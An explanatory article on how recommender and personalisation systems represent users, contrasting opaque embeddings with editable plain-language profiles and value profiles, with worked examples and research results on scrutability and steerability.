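# Plain-language user profiles and learned embeddings: which can people inspect, correct and steer?

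## How a system represents a user, in numbers or in words

A user representation is whatever a system stores about one person and uses to adapt its output to that person. Film services, online shops, news apps and chat assistants all keep them. Most often the representation is an embedding, a list of numbers learned from data that stands for a user or an item. Its individual coordinates usually have no stated meaning. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such vectors as central to modern recommendation and personalisation, but also dense and opaque.

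Instead of an embedding, a system can take as input a natural-language profile, a short written description of a person's preferences or values. Anyone can read such a profile and delete a sentence that is wrong, but the deletion may not change the output. The sentence may have had no effect in the first place, or the system may reach the same result from data it does not display. Which form people can inspect, correct and steer therefore depends on the whole system, and stating the question precisely requires some definitions.

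### From ratings to a vector

Marta, an invented user of a streaming service, has given five stars to two slow family dramas, four to a dry comedy and one to a war film. The service needs to predict how she would rate a comedy set in a hospital that she has not seen.

Collaborative filtering makes that guess from the behaviour of many people with similar histories. It needs no description of Marta and none of the film. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain the variety that did well in the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings. Matrix factorisation gives every user and every film a vector, typically of 20 to 100 numbers. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, an operation known as the dot product. With only two coordinates, let Marta be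 (0.8, −0.3) and the hospital comedy (0.5, 0.9):

0.8 × 0.5 + (−0.3) × 0.9 = 0.40 − 0.27 = 0.13

The score is added to a baseline to predict the rating. If the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, this film tends to get 0.1 more than average, and Marta tends to give 0.3 less, then the baseline is 3.5 stars. Adding the score of 0.13 gives a prediction of 3.63.

The system learns these numbers from past ratings. It predicts each rating, then adjusts both vectors slightly to reduce the error. Suppose Marta watches the film and gives it 4.5 stars. The score should have been 1.0, so the error is 0.87. With a step size of 0.1, a fixed baseline and no other corrections, the system adds 0.087 times the film's vector to Marta's and 0.087 times Marta's to the film's. Her vector becomes about (0.84, −0.22), the film's becomes about (0.57, 0.87), and the score rises to 0.29. Because the film's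 vector has changed too, Marta's rating slightly alters the film's predicted rating for everyone else.

### Why the coordinates are no use to an editor

If Marta could open the file as it stood before that update, she would find 0.8 and −0.3 without labels. Labels would not help her much. Turn both vectors a quarter-turn anticlockwise, which sends any (x, y) to (−y, x). Marta becomes (0.3, 0.8), the film becomes (−0.9, 0.5), and the score is

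0.3 × (−0.9) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.27 + 0.40 = 0.13

exactly as before. This is no accident of the numbers chosen. A rotation R satisfies RᵀR = I, so (Rp)·(Rq) = pᵀRᵀRq = p·q for every user p and every film q at once. Rotation also leaves the length of each vector alone, so the usual penalty on long vectors, which training includes to stop the model from fitting noise, cannot favour one orientation over another. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, treat it as well known that any rotation of a solution is again a solution. *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025) gives a wider version: apply any invertible matrix to the user vectors and the matching inverse to the item vectors, and every score stays put. A suitable penalty rules out the stretching but not the rotations.

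Suppose Marta now sets her second coordinate to zero. In the first version she becomes (0.8, 0), and the prediction for the hospital comedy rises from 0.13 to 0.40. In the rotated version, which made identical predictions before the edit, she becomes (0.3, 0), and the prediction for the same film falls to −0.27. The edit also affects every other film in the catalogue. In the first version, the prediction for each film changes by 0.3 times that film's second coordinate, whatever kind of film it is.

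A system could instead interpret Marta's vector by showing her the films whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. Rotating all the vectors together preserves the angles between them, but rescaling their coordinates can change those angles. Steck and colleagues proved that, under one common training objective, multiplying a coordinate by some factor for users and dividing it by the same factor for items changes the angles without changing any prediction. In an extreme case they work out, each item is similar only to itself.

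A direction in an embedding space can correspond to something a person would recognise. Koren and colleagues found that one of the two strongest dimensions in the Netflix data ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, though they allow that other dimensions may be "completely uninterpretable". Methods like that of Kozaczuk and colleagues look for recognisable directions and name them. Numbers can also be readable when each has a named meaning. Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, discuss educational models that give a pupil one proficiency score per named skill. A teacher can understand a low score for division, but such scores cannot record a specific misconception, such as forgetting to carry when adding, which a sentence can describe.

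### The same person in two sentences

Here is Marta as a natural-language profile: "Marta likes slow family dramas and dry comedies. She avoids violent films, war films above all."

A language model can predict Marta's rating of the hospital comedy from these sentences and a line about the comedy. The system has an encoder, which turns a person's past behaviour into a representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into predictions. Here the encoder is a language model that writes the profile from Marta's ratings. In Berthon and van der Schaar's notation, slightly simplified, the encoder computes S = f(X), where X is a pupil's record of answers and S is a written summary. The decoder computes g(q, S), the probability that the pupil will answer question q correctly.

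X does not appear in g, so S is a bottleneck, meaning that everything the system has on the person must pass through it. Marta's single star for the war film can affect a prediction only through the summary's words about violent films. A person can also intervene between the two steps. Berthon and van der Schaar suggest that teachers add what they have noticed in class to the summary before the decoder runs. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) base their case for plain-language profiles on the same separation of the two steps in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*.

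Matrix factorisation has a similar structure, with training in the encoder's role and the dot product in the decoder's. The basic model represents Marta only by her vector and a term for her habit of marking low. The vector is therefore a bottleneck too, but unlike the written profile, Marta can't read it. A recommender that uses a written profile may still use vectors at a later step. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recommenders that prompt a language model to score each item from those that convert the profile into an embedding and rank items by closeness to it. In the embedding-based kind, Marta edits the words and the system computes a new vector from them.

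Natural-language profiles can describe values as well as tastes. A value profile states the values thought to lie behind a person's judgements, for instance that someone puts free expression ahead of protection from offence. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use an encoder to infer such profiles from a handful of a person's ratings, though they note that one could also ask the person. In chat assistants, a reward model may use the profile to score a language model's answers by how much people, or one person, would prefer them.

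### Scrutability and steerability

Efforts to let people inspect how a system represents them predate large language models. In the early 1990s, Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, built software for making user models that the people they described could open and check. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) reports two applications, a film adviser and a program that coached people in using their text editor. Kay defines a user model as "any individual, dynamic and explicit model the system holds about the user".

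In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) imagines a reader called Jane whose electronic newspaper selects a story about a Flipper film for her. If Jane wonders why, a proper answer needs both the value the system has stored for her interest in Flipper films and a record of how it arrived at that value, perhaps from her high ratings of earlier Flipper films or from orders that an online shop passed on. Kay's group designed a format that keeps this record, the accretion representation, so that the interface can explain each conclusion by its sources and by how the system interpreted them. Kay's strongest reason for doing this was that people should be able to feel in control. There was also a legal reason, since the 1995 European data protection directive required an "intelligible form" of the data and any available information about its source.

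Scrutability is how far a person can examine, understand and correct what a system holds about them. In *Learner Control* (2001), Kay argues that learners should also be able to examine the processes behind a model's conclusions, and to run what-if experiments on their own models and undo them afterwards. Kay adds that programmers become more accountable if they know that a model's owner will have access to it. Tutor3, a web-based teaching system from Kay's university, applied scrutability to lesson pages. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes a link at the foot of each adapted page. The link opened a view that showed included passages on a green background and excluded ones on red, and traced each to one answer in the learner's profile.

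A written profile meets about half of that standard. Radlinski and colleagues count language as scrutable if it is short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly, and Marta's two sentences qualify. But she can't tell from them that the remark about war films is based on one rating, which Kay's accretion record would have shown. Users can also have trouble understanding the words in a profile, as in Kay's example of a learner who opens a mathematics model and finds an entry for "minuend".

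Steerability is the extent to which a deliberate change to the representation produces the intended change in the system's output. For the recommenders that Zhou and colleagues study, this means that the recommendations change appropriately when a user edits the profile. Users can also steer in other ways, such as by adjusting the weight of a tag or revising their viewing history. Marta can even steer an embedding by rating a dozen hospital comedies, but she won't see how her vector has changed. A system can be steerable without being scrutable, or scrutable without being steerable. For example, a slider marked "more adventurous" changes the recommendations without showing users how the system represents them. If a profile page has no connection to the recommendations, users can learn something from reading it, but editing it has no effect on what they are recommended.

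### Four questions

A service that shows Marta a profile and invites her to edit it can fail her in several independent ways. Four questions separate them:

1. Is the description true of the person?
2. Does the system use it?
3. Does the system use anything else that the person cannot see?
4. Does an edit change what it should, and nothing more?

A profile can match the data and still be wrong about the user. Koren and colleagues mention that the person doing the rating may change within one household. If Marta's nephew watches cartoons on her account, even an encoder that works perfectly will write that she loves cartoons, and checking the profile against the ratings will not reveal the error.

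One can find out whether the system uses the profile by changing it and observing the effect. The idea is familiar from concept-based models, which first predict features that people understand (black wings, medium size) and then use those features to predict a label, such as a bird's species. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes the accuracy of the features from intervenability, the field's term for whether the final prediction improves when the correct features replace the predicted ones. Similarly, one can change "avoids violent films" to "enjoys violent films" in Marta's profile while holding everything else fixed. If the ranking stays the same, the system wasn't using that sentence.

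A hidden channel is information about the person that affects the output but does not appear in the profile shown to them. Some concept-based models deliberately include a side connection that carries unlabelled information from the input straight to the final prediction. Recommenders could have a hidden channel too, since Koren and colleagues show how to add a person's browsing, purchases, age group, postcode and income level to the vector. A service could show Marta a two-sentence profile while also using all of that data. The readable part of a profile can also hide information. A feature score of 0.73, instead of a plain yes, can carry information about something other than the feature. Text might do the same if training rewarded an encoder only for the decoder's accuracy, because a phrase could then come to signal more than its ordinary meaning. Sorensen and colleagues left their encoder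 untrained partly to keep its profiles understandable.

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that every such leak is a fault. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model confined to them will often predict badly, and some leakage is benign, meaning that it improves accuracy while corrections still work. To get this kind of leakage, training must also minimise the model's errors when all its concepts have their correct values. The argument is good if the aim is to recommend films, because Marta's taste surely does not fit into two sentences, but weaker if the aim is to let her see what the service holds about her. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, leaky or not. Even so, with a strict bottleneck, but not a leaky one, Marta could be sure that her postcode does not affect her recommendations unless the profile mentions it.

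Edit locality is the property that an edit changes what it is about and leaves the rest as it was. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure failures of edit locality in language models that rewrite texts to order, and the method also applies to recommendations. For example, Marta's recommendations might start at (0.6, 0.5) on scales from 0 to 1 for violence and comedy. She edits her profile to bring violence down to 0.2 and leaves comedy alone, so the target is (0.2, 0.5). The new list scores (0.3, 0.1).

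Marta wanted violence to fall by 0.4, and it fell by 0.3. The shortfall of 0.1, divided by the 0.4 requested, gives a miscalibration of 0.25. Comedy fell by 0.4, which she had not asked for. The list moved a total distance of 0.5 (the square root of 0.3² + 0.4²), so the side effect is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, where zero is ideal. A test that measured only violence would have scored the edit as a fair success. Choosing the scales still takes judgement, because Marta may or may not have wanted thrillers to disappear along with the violence.

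## The 2022 proposal to represent users in plain language

In 2022, Radlinski and four colleagues at Google argued for building recommenders that represent each person with a short written summary. The system may learn about someone from ratings, clicks, reviews or the person's own account, but the summary is a strict bottleneck because the system must recommend from it alone. The summary must also be short and clear enough for the person to review and edit.

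People can read a paragraph about their own tastes but not an embedding, so if a recommender relied only on such a paragraph, they could see and change all the information it used about them. By 2022, large language models seemed able to write these paragraphs from data and match them against films or events. Radlinski and colleagues argue that a recommender could become scrutable without becoming much worse, though they do not insist that its recommendations would improve much.

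In 2022 the proposal was mostly conjecture. In a small trial, the researchers gave LaMDA, a Google language model, three worked examples followed by a one-line description of a taste, and the model produced film titles with reasons. Most of the titles were apt, but for films in which the murderer is involved from the beginning, the model included *Se7en* and falsely explained that the film reveals its killer at the start. The researchers add that describing one taste in a line is much simpler than summarizing everything a real person enjoys.

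### From ratings to an edited summary

Radlinski and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented viewer.

| Stage | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Ratings | Liked *Star Trek*, *Kill Bill*, *Persona*, *The Piano*, *The Legend of 1900* and *The Shawshank Redemption*. Disliked *Memento*, *The Hangover* and *Saving Private Ryan*. |
| Generated summary | Likes dramas about unusual personalities, science fiction and prison films. Dislikes romantic comedies, Second World War films and complicated films. |
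| First recommendations | *Mission to Mars*, *The Waterboy*, *The Green Mile*, *Felon* |
| Edited summary | Likes dramas about unusual personalities, the more refined romantic comedies, and hopeful science fiction, especially at the end of the week. Likes Pixar films but has seen them all. Dislikes drunken behaviour, young people's antics, dystopias, and violence unless the cinematography is superb. |
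| New recommendations | *Roman Holiday*, *No Country for Old Men*, *Arrival*, *The Iron Giant* |

The mistakes in the generated summary are reasonable guesses. It lists a liking for prison films based on one film set in a prison, which led to recommendations of *The Green Mile* and *Felon*. It also attributes a low rating for *The Hangover* to a dislike of romantic comedies, when the viewer disliked the drunkenness. The rating fits both explanations, but the viewer can state the right one in a sentence. Some of the edits, such as the remark about the end of the week, would be hard to express through ratings. The viewer has also run out of Pixar films, and the new list includes *The Iron Giant*, an animated film from another studio.

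Editing took this viewer some work. Only the phrase about unusual personalities survived unchanged, and the summary grew from 28 words to 70.

### What each benefit depends on

Transparency depends on the rule that the summary is the recommender's only input. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, distinguish transparency from justification. A transparent system gives an honest account of how it selects items, while a justification is a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with the selection. If the recommender also uses a person's clicks, the summary becomes only a justification, and the person can no longer use it to find and remove a criterion they object to. Meta's CLEAR lets people on Instagram and Facebook edit a list of inferred interests, but that list is not the recommender's only input.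 Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, do not claim that users can see everything the system has learned about them.

The second benefit is that people can correct errors, such as a recommender returning to a topic that interested them for only a week. Such errors are common enough to matter, even though 393 users who reviewed CLEAR rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being interested in it, and 29% were interests they no longer had. In those cases the system had recorded their behaviour correctly but inferred the wrong interests from it.

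Correction only works if people notice the error, can fix it with little effort and get better recommendations as a result. Radlinski and colleagues acknowledge that users of early document-filtering systems gained nothing by editing their profiles, and in the later YourNews experiment users' edits made recommendations worse. The researchers respond that those early profiles consisted of keywords, and that the tests should be repeated now that machines handle language better.

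A person's tastes can also change suddenly, such as after a new relationship. In a system built on ratings, the person would have to revise many old ratings to shift the recommendations. Radlinski and colleagues hypothesise that with a summary, changing a sentence or two would be enough. They suggest measuring this by counting how many ratings a user would have to change to get the same effect as adding or deleting one sentence. The benefit disappears if the system later regenerates the summary from the old ratings and overwrites the edit. Radlinski and colleagues therefore propose keeping what the user has confirmed separate from what the system has inferred. CLEAR does this by storing a user's additions and removals separately, and they override later inferences until the user changes them.

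The argument about aspirations comes from *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016). Someone who wants to eat better or broaden their taste in films has no past behaviour that reflects this goal, and a recommender trained on what they did before will reinforce their old habits. They can add the goal to a written summary, but this helps only if the system should give the goal more weight than their past behaviour.

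New users have no record, but they can write a paragraph about themselves. The premise here is that such a paragraph is about as useful to a recommender as a handful of ratings. Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*. They asked crowd workers to describe the films they liked and disliked, and to name five of each. The same people then rated 40 films, half of them chosen at random. A version of PaLM, a Google language model, ranked the films by how probable each title was as a continuation of the person's description. Using only the descriptions, and with no training for the task, the model was competitive with collaborative filtering based on the named films. This supports the premise for new users. For people with long histories, using text alone reduces accuracy, so TEARS, a later recommender, combines a text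 summary with a hidden vector.

Finally, a person could keep a summary of their interests outside any one service and decide which services to share it with. Another service could use the summary if its model interprets the words in the same way, which Radlinski and colleagues did not test. Marta's vector, (0.8, −0.3), can't be shared like this because it predicts nothing without the film vectors that the same service trained alongside it. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024), a survey, also lists privacy among the potential benefits of editable profiles. But if Marta deletes a sentence from her summary, the service still has the ratings behind that sentence unless she can delete those too.

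### Why there are two steps and a length limit

Most recommenders learn the user representation and the recommendations together, and the representation can take whatever form predicts best. Radlinski and colleagues split the work into two steps, writing a summary of the user and recommending from it, because a person can only intervene between the steps if the summary is readable. The split also lets researchers use language models that already write and interpret text well, and test each step separately. They can check whether the summary is correct and fluent and whether the recommendations are ranked well. They can also test whether the whole system responds to an edit with the result the user wanted.

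Recommending from a summary differs from ordinary search because a profile lists separate interests, while a search query usually lists conditions that a result must meet all at once. A recommender should find Marta some slow family dramas and some dry comedies, whereas a search engine given her profile might look for a slow, dry family comedy-drama.

Radlinski and colleagues leave open the option of training both steps together, which could improve accuracy but might cause the words to drift from their ordinary meaning.

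Radlinski and colleagues include the length limit in their definition of the task. A longer summary can hold more about a person's tastes but takes more effort to check, and with no limit a system could write out every rating as a sentence. In Balog and colleagues' 2019 system, recommendations improved substantially as the profile grew from 5 statements to 15, and more slowly after that. Radlinski and colleagues expect the limit to hurt most for people with long histories, because a conventional recommender can learn from each new rating but the summary may not have room for it. They also ask whether a summary should describe some of a person's interests perfectly or all of them roughly. They suspect that people differ in how much quality they would give up for scrutability, and suggest letting each person choose.

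Another drawback of short summaries is that they cannot list every film a person has watched, and people mostly want recommendations for things they have not seen. Radlinski and colleagues therefore relax their own rule and accept that the system may need the viewing history as side information, if only to filter out repeats. They treat this as an open problem, since a filter that users cannot inspect would still have a small, hidden effect on their recommendations.

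### When people say one thing and choose another

People's stated preferences (what they say they want) can differ from their revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want). Radlinski and colleagues concede that, as a result, a summary that fits someone's behaviour may not match how they would describe themselves, and one that matches their description may not predict what they choose.

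Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the interests users selected with what they clicked in six months of logs from a news app. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked most was among their selected interests. When Park randomly shuffled the selections among users, the figure was still 62%. Park also compared each user's selected categories with their three most-clicked ones, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. A user who selects five categories, two of which are among their top three, scores 2/6, or 0.33. The average was 0.23, against 0.16 for the shuffled selections. Stated interests therefore give some information about what people read, but not much. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of preference, since 65% of them came through the app's headline sections.

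In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young American adults who said they wanted high-quality content but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants attributed this to feeds that rank for engagement. When they arranged a news feed for an imaginary person, they found the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. The study cannot show how common this gap between stated preferences and behaviour is, because the researchers recruited only people who had it.

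CLEAR's figures from Instagram are consistent with this. Users liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on each matching video and skipped more of them within three seconds. The two sets of videos may differ in other ways, so the declared interests may not be the cause of these differences.

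Ekstrand and Willemsen offer two explanations for why a person says one thing and does another. The person may not understand their own desires, which makes their behaviour the better guide. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on it make things worse. The click log would look the same in both cases. Radlinski and colleagues offer no remedy for this gap, but they lean towards what people say because they count aspirations as a benefit.

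This affects how to test whether a profile is true. If Marta adds that she wants to start watching documentaries, a test against her viewing history will count the sentence as an error. Sanner and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting descriptions and favourite films in one sitting, so that the two would agree as far as possible. Their results therefore don't show how well text works when the two diverge. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of preference. A language model estimates how the user would judge an item in light of a written request, and the recommender adds that estimate to its usual engagement signals.

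### Ambiguity, vocabulary and effort

The same words can mean different things to the user and the system. "Star Wars" could mean one film, a series or a whole fictional universe, and people disagree about what is funny. When a profile has only a few sentences, one misreading can spoil much of the result, as can a system that is highly sensitive to small changes in wording. Radlinski and colleagues suggest that the system detect likely misunderstandings and tell the user how it has interpreted a phrase. Explanations of individual recommendations could also help by showing the user which line in the profile is too vague.

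People may also lack the words for their tastes. A film critic can describe a preference precisely, but many viewers get no further than "I like sci-fi". The proposal would let people choose among ready-made phrases, taken from reviews or written by experts or language models, so that they can recognise a good description instead of writing one. Earlier evidence suggests that asking people questions also helps. *Coached Conversational Preference Elicitation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2019) analysed 502 conversations in which a person playing a digital assistant asked crowd workers about films. The workers named a genre or category in 95% of the conversations and an actor, director or other person in only 33%, but when asked what had appealed to them, they talked at length about story, plot and characters.

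Radlinski and colleagues admit that they assume, but have not shown, that text is easier to work with than numbers. They propose short summaries, consistent phrasing and perhaps pictures or audio clips alongside the text. They also want researchers to compare the time a person spends on a summary with the number of ratings the person could have given in that time.

### The 2019 system and its hidden weights

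Balog and colleagues had already built a recommender that described its users in sentences, but the sentences were assembled from tags such as "action" or "twist ending". The system converts ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and gives each tag the average rating of the films that carry it. Suppose a viewer has rated three science fiction films −1 and a fourth, about space exploration, +1. The weight for science fiction is (−1 − 1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = −0.5. To weight the combination of science fiction and space exploration, the system subtracts this from the average for films that carry both tags, which gives 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. A template then turns the pair into a statement that the viewer doesn't like science fiction unless it is about space exploration. In practice, four ratings would be too few, because each statement has to pass a test of statistical significance. The system shows the five statements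 that best combine strength, significance and coverage of the person's ratings, each with an example film.

In the user study, 122 crowd workers rated between 20 and 80 films and, about a day later, judged sentences that the system had derived from those ratings. They could accept a whole sentence, part of it, only the example film, or nothing. They accepted the full preference in 57% of the sentences with one tag and 34% of those with two. In about a third of cases they agreed only with the example. The system used simple arithmetic on the workers' own recent ratings, so the weak point was inferring a general taste from particular films. Balog and colleagues suspect that the tags, which other viewers had supplied, often did not fit the films.

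The system then replaced the statements that people had rejected with the next-best candidates. Balog and colleagues measured the effect with NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the films a person likes come near the top of the list. For the first five films, NDCG rose from 0.748 to 0.751 when the ranking also used each film's general popularity, and fell from 0.543 to 0.530 when it did not. Neither change was statistically significant. Balog and colleagues conclude that they achieved scrutability, but these results are too weak to support that claim. The profile also had little room to improve the ranking, since a list of the most popular films, identical for everyone, scored 0.721.

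Balog and colleagues compared two versions of the system. The "partially transparent" version displays five statements but ranks films using all the candidate statements it has derived, while the "fully transparent" version ranks films using only the five it displays. The partially transparent version scored 0.782 and the fully transparent version 0.748, so the recommendations were better when the ranking also used statements the user could not see.

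Even the fully transparent version of the 2019 system relied on information missing from its summary, as Radlinski and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that system, acknowledge in a footnote. The summary's sentences contained only "like" and "don't like", while the ranking used the numerical weight behind each. Suppose two viewers both read that they like comedies and like war films, but the first has weights of 0.9 for comedies and 0.2 for war films, and the second has the reverse. Other things being equal, the first will see comedies at the top and the second will see war films, and neither can find the reason in the text. Users could delete a statement but not weaken it. Under the rule Radlinski and colleagues proposed in 2022, the strength of a preference would have to appear in the words themselves, as in the difference between "don't like" and "hate", where the user could change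 it.

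## Value profiles that predict how people judge moral and political questions

Sorensen and colleagues built a two-step system much like the one Radlinski and colleagues had proposed for films, but used it to predict how people judge political opinions, moral questions and offensive language. It matters more that these descriptions are true than that descriptions of film tastes are. A service that wrongly concludes that Marta likes prison films may make her waste an evening on one, but wrongly concluding that she dislikes immigrants insults her, and could harm her if anyone else saw the profile.

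Developers train models on people's judgments, such as whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's answer is good. They usually treat disagreement in these judgments as noise around one correct label, but Sorensen and colleagues treat it as information about the people judging. Sorensen and colleagues model each person separately, because modeling the spread of answers across a whole population would not show who disagrees or why, and grouping people by age or country ignores disagreements within each group. They ask what kind of description of each person a model needs.

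### From ratings to a profile and back

The system randomly divides each person's ratings into fitting ratings and held-back ratings. The encoder, a language model, receives the fitting ratings and a prompt that asks for a bulleted list of values or beliefs the person may have, general enough to apply in other situations. The prompt also includes the sentence "It is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive." If Marta has called several crude jokes harmless, the encoder might write that she tolerates offensive language and cares more about a speaker's intent than the effect. The decoder uses this list to assign a probability to each possible answer to the held-back questions.

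Sorensen and colleagues trained the decoder, a version of Google's open model Gemma 2, on half of the people in each dataset and tested it on the other half, repeating this with five random divisions. The decoder's only information about each test participant came from that person's profile. They compared two sizes of Gemma 2 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, as encoders.

They froze the encoder, so training changed only the decoder. This kept the profiles in ordinary language and avoided tying the encoder to one dataset, and the encoder already worked well without further training. However, the decoder could still learn to use hidden signals in the profiles, such as a habit of phrasing that happened to go with certain answers.

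### How to measure usable information

Sorensen and colleagues compare descriptions of a person by measuring how much each one improves the decoder's predictions. If the decoder assigns probability p to the person's actual answer, its loss is −ln p. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.30 when p is 0.1.

They train one decoder on the questions alone and another on the questions together with the profiles. Then they average each decoder's losses over the held-back ratings of people new to both. With X for the questions, Y for the answers and V for the profiles, the usable information in the profiles is

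I(V → Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, V)

where each H is an average loss. Because the losses use natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Strictly, H is the lowest average loss that any model of a given kind could reach, and the trained decoder gives an estimate of it. The information is called "usable" because the definition is limited to one kind of model. In classical information theory, an encrypted copy of Marta's ratings contains as much information as the ratings themselves, but a language model without the key could predict nothing from it. A summary cannot contain more information than the ratings it is based on, but it may contain more that a particular model can use.

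Suppose the average loss is 1.00 nats with no information about the person, 0.80 with examples of the person's own ratings and 0.85 with a profile. The examples reduce the loss by 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 nats and the profile reduces it by 1.00 − 0.85 = 0.15, so the profile preserves 0.15 / 0.20, or 75%, of the usable information in the examples.

The percentage doesn't measure how predictable the person is. The profile in this example keeps most of the improvement, but the improvement is small. A loss of 1.00 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.37 for the answer the person gave, a loss of 0.85 to 0.43 and a loss of 0.80 to 0.45.

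### Results on six datasets

The table gives the usable information, in nats, from three sources: the largest set of examples tested, Gemini's profiles, and all the demographic answers combined.

| Dataset | Judgements | Raters | Ratings | Examples | Profile | Demographics | Preserved by profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpinionQA | US political and social opinions | 10,000 | 731,000 | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0.128 | 74% |
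| Hatespeech-Kumar | Whether a comment is toxic | 864 | 37,000 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.003 | 76% |
| DICES | Whether a conversation is toxic | 160 | 65,000 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.002 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | Whether an action is moral | 4,500 | 199,000 | 0.305 | 0.286 | none | 94% |
| Habermas-Likert | UK political opinions | 259 | 3,100 | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 52% |
| Prism | Which chatbot answer is better | 1,400 | 8,000 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 220% |

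Examples were generally the most informative description, followed by profiles and then demographics. On the four large datasets, the profiles preserved over 70% of the usable information in the examples. Sorensen and colleagues put little weight on the results for Habermas-Likert and Prism, which have fewer than 10,000 ratings each. Prism's figure of 220% is unreliable because it is the ratio of two very small numbers.

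Even on the large datasets, accuracy gains were moderate. On OpinionQA, the decoder picked the right answer 52.0% of the time with no information about the person, 60.3% with a profile and 62.3% with up to 32 examples. On DICES, the profile raised accuracy from 71.8% to 75.7%.

The percentages may make the profiles look better than they are. In the main text, Sorensen and colleagues describe each profile as a summary of the same examples that the decoder received in the comparison. According to their reproducibility notes, however, the encoder read all of a person's fitting ratings, while the decoder received at most 16 or 32 of them. In DICES, people gave about 400 ratings each, and the decoder received at most 16. A profile based on a couple of hundred ratings should do well against 16, so the 71% probably overstates how much of the information in the ratings a profile keeps.

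The best result came from ValuePrism, a collection of values, rights and duties rather than data from individual people. Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as if it were one rater, so the encoder had to recover a single principle from judgements that follow it. ValuePrism is therefore the one dataset where the true profile is known. When the decoder received the true principle, a single sentence, the usable information rose to 0.358 nats, more than from 32 example judgements. This is encouraging for anyone who would rather state their values than have a model infer them, but real people hold many values at once. The evidence that profiles predict people comes from opinion surveys and toxicity ratings, and very little of it comes from moral questions.

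OpinionQA is the exception to the ranking. Demographics did better there than profiles because the survey's background questions include political ideology, which already describes some of a person's values. Ideology alone gave 0.091 nats, while sex, education and income gave 0.002 each. When Sorensen and colleagues separated the background questions about identity from those about values, the identity questions gave 0.015 nats and the value questions 0.106. Profiles and demographics together gave 0.158 nats, as much as the 32 examples.

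How well profiles work depends heavily on the encoder, the model that writes them. In the hate speech data, profiles from the smaller Gemma model preserved only 18% of the usable information, against 76% for Gemini's. In DICES, profiles from both Gemma models made predictions worse than having no profile. Profiles also did not significantly help the decoder predict the written reasons people gave for their opinions in the Habermas-Likert data, although examples did. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that examples also reveal a person's writing style, or that this dataset was too small to train on.

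The decoder's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. People with the same values can still answer differently, and a calibrated decoder can reflect that in its probabilities. But both calibration and accuracy were worse when the decoder had not been trained on the dataset. A value profile would therefore predict answers less well at another service whose model had not learned from other people's answers to similar questions.

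### Sharing eight profiles among everyone

Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to sort people into groups. They picked 100 profiles at random, ran the decoder on every question with each profile, and calculated how badly each one predicted each person's ratings. They then searched for the small set of profiles that gave the lowest total loss when each person was assigned the profile in the set that predicted their ratings best.

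For example, suppose profile A gives losses of 0.4 for Marta, 0.8 for Ben and 0.5 for Chloe, profile B gives 0.9, 0.3 and 1.0, and profile C gives 0.6 for all three. If only two profiles are allowed, A and B give a total loss of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2, while either pair that includes C gives 1.5. The search therefore keeps A and B, and groups Marta with Chloe. Unlike ordinary clustering of raters, this method doesn't require people to have rated the same items, because the decoder can apply any profile to any question.

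In OpinionQA, two profiles preserved more than half of the usable information, and four predicted people's answers better than their stated ideology did. One group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the encoder had received no demographic data. The DICES groups each mixed people of different ages, genders, races, education levels and countries. With two profiles, the DICES groups separated people with a high tolerance for offensive language from people who react strongly to overt negativity. Groups worked less well for hate speech and ValuePrism, where eight profiles preserved 46% and 23% of the usable information, respectively.

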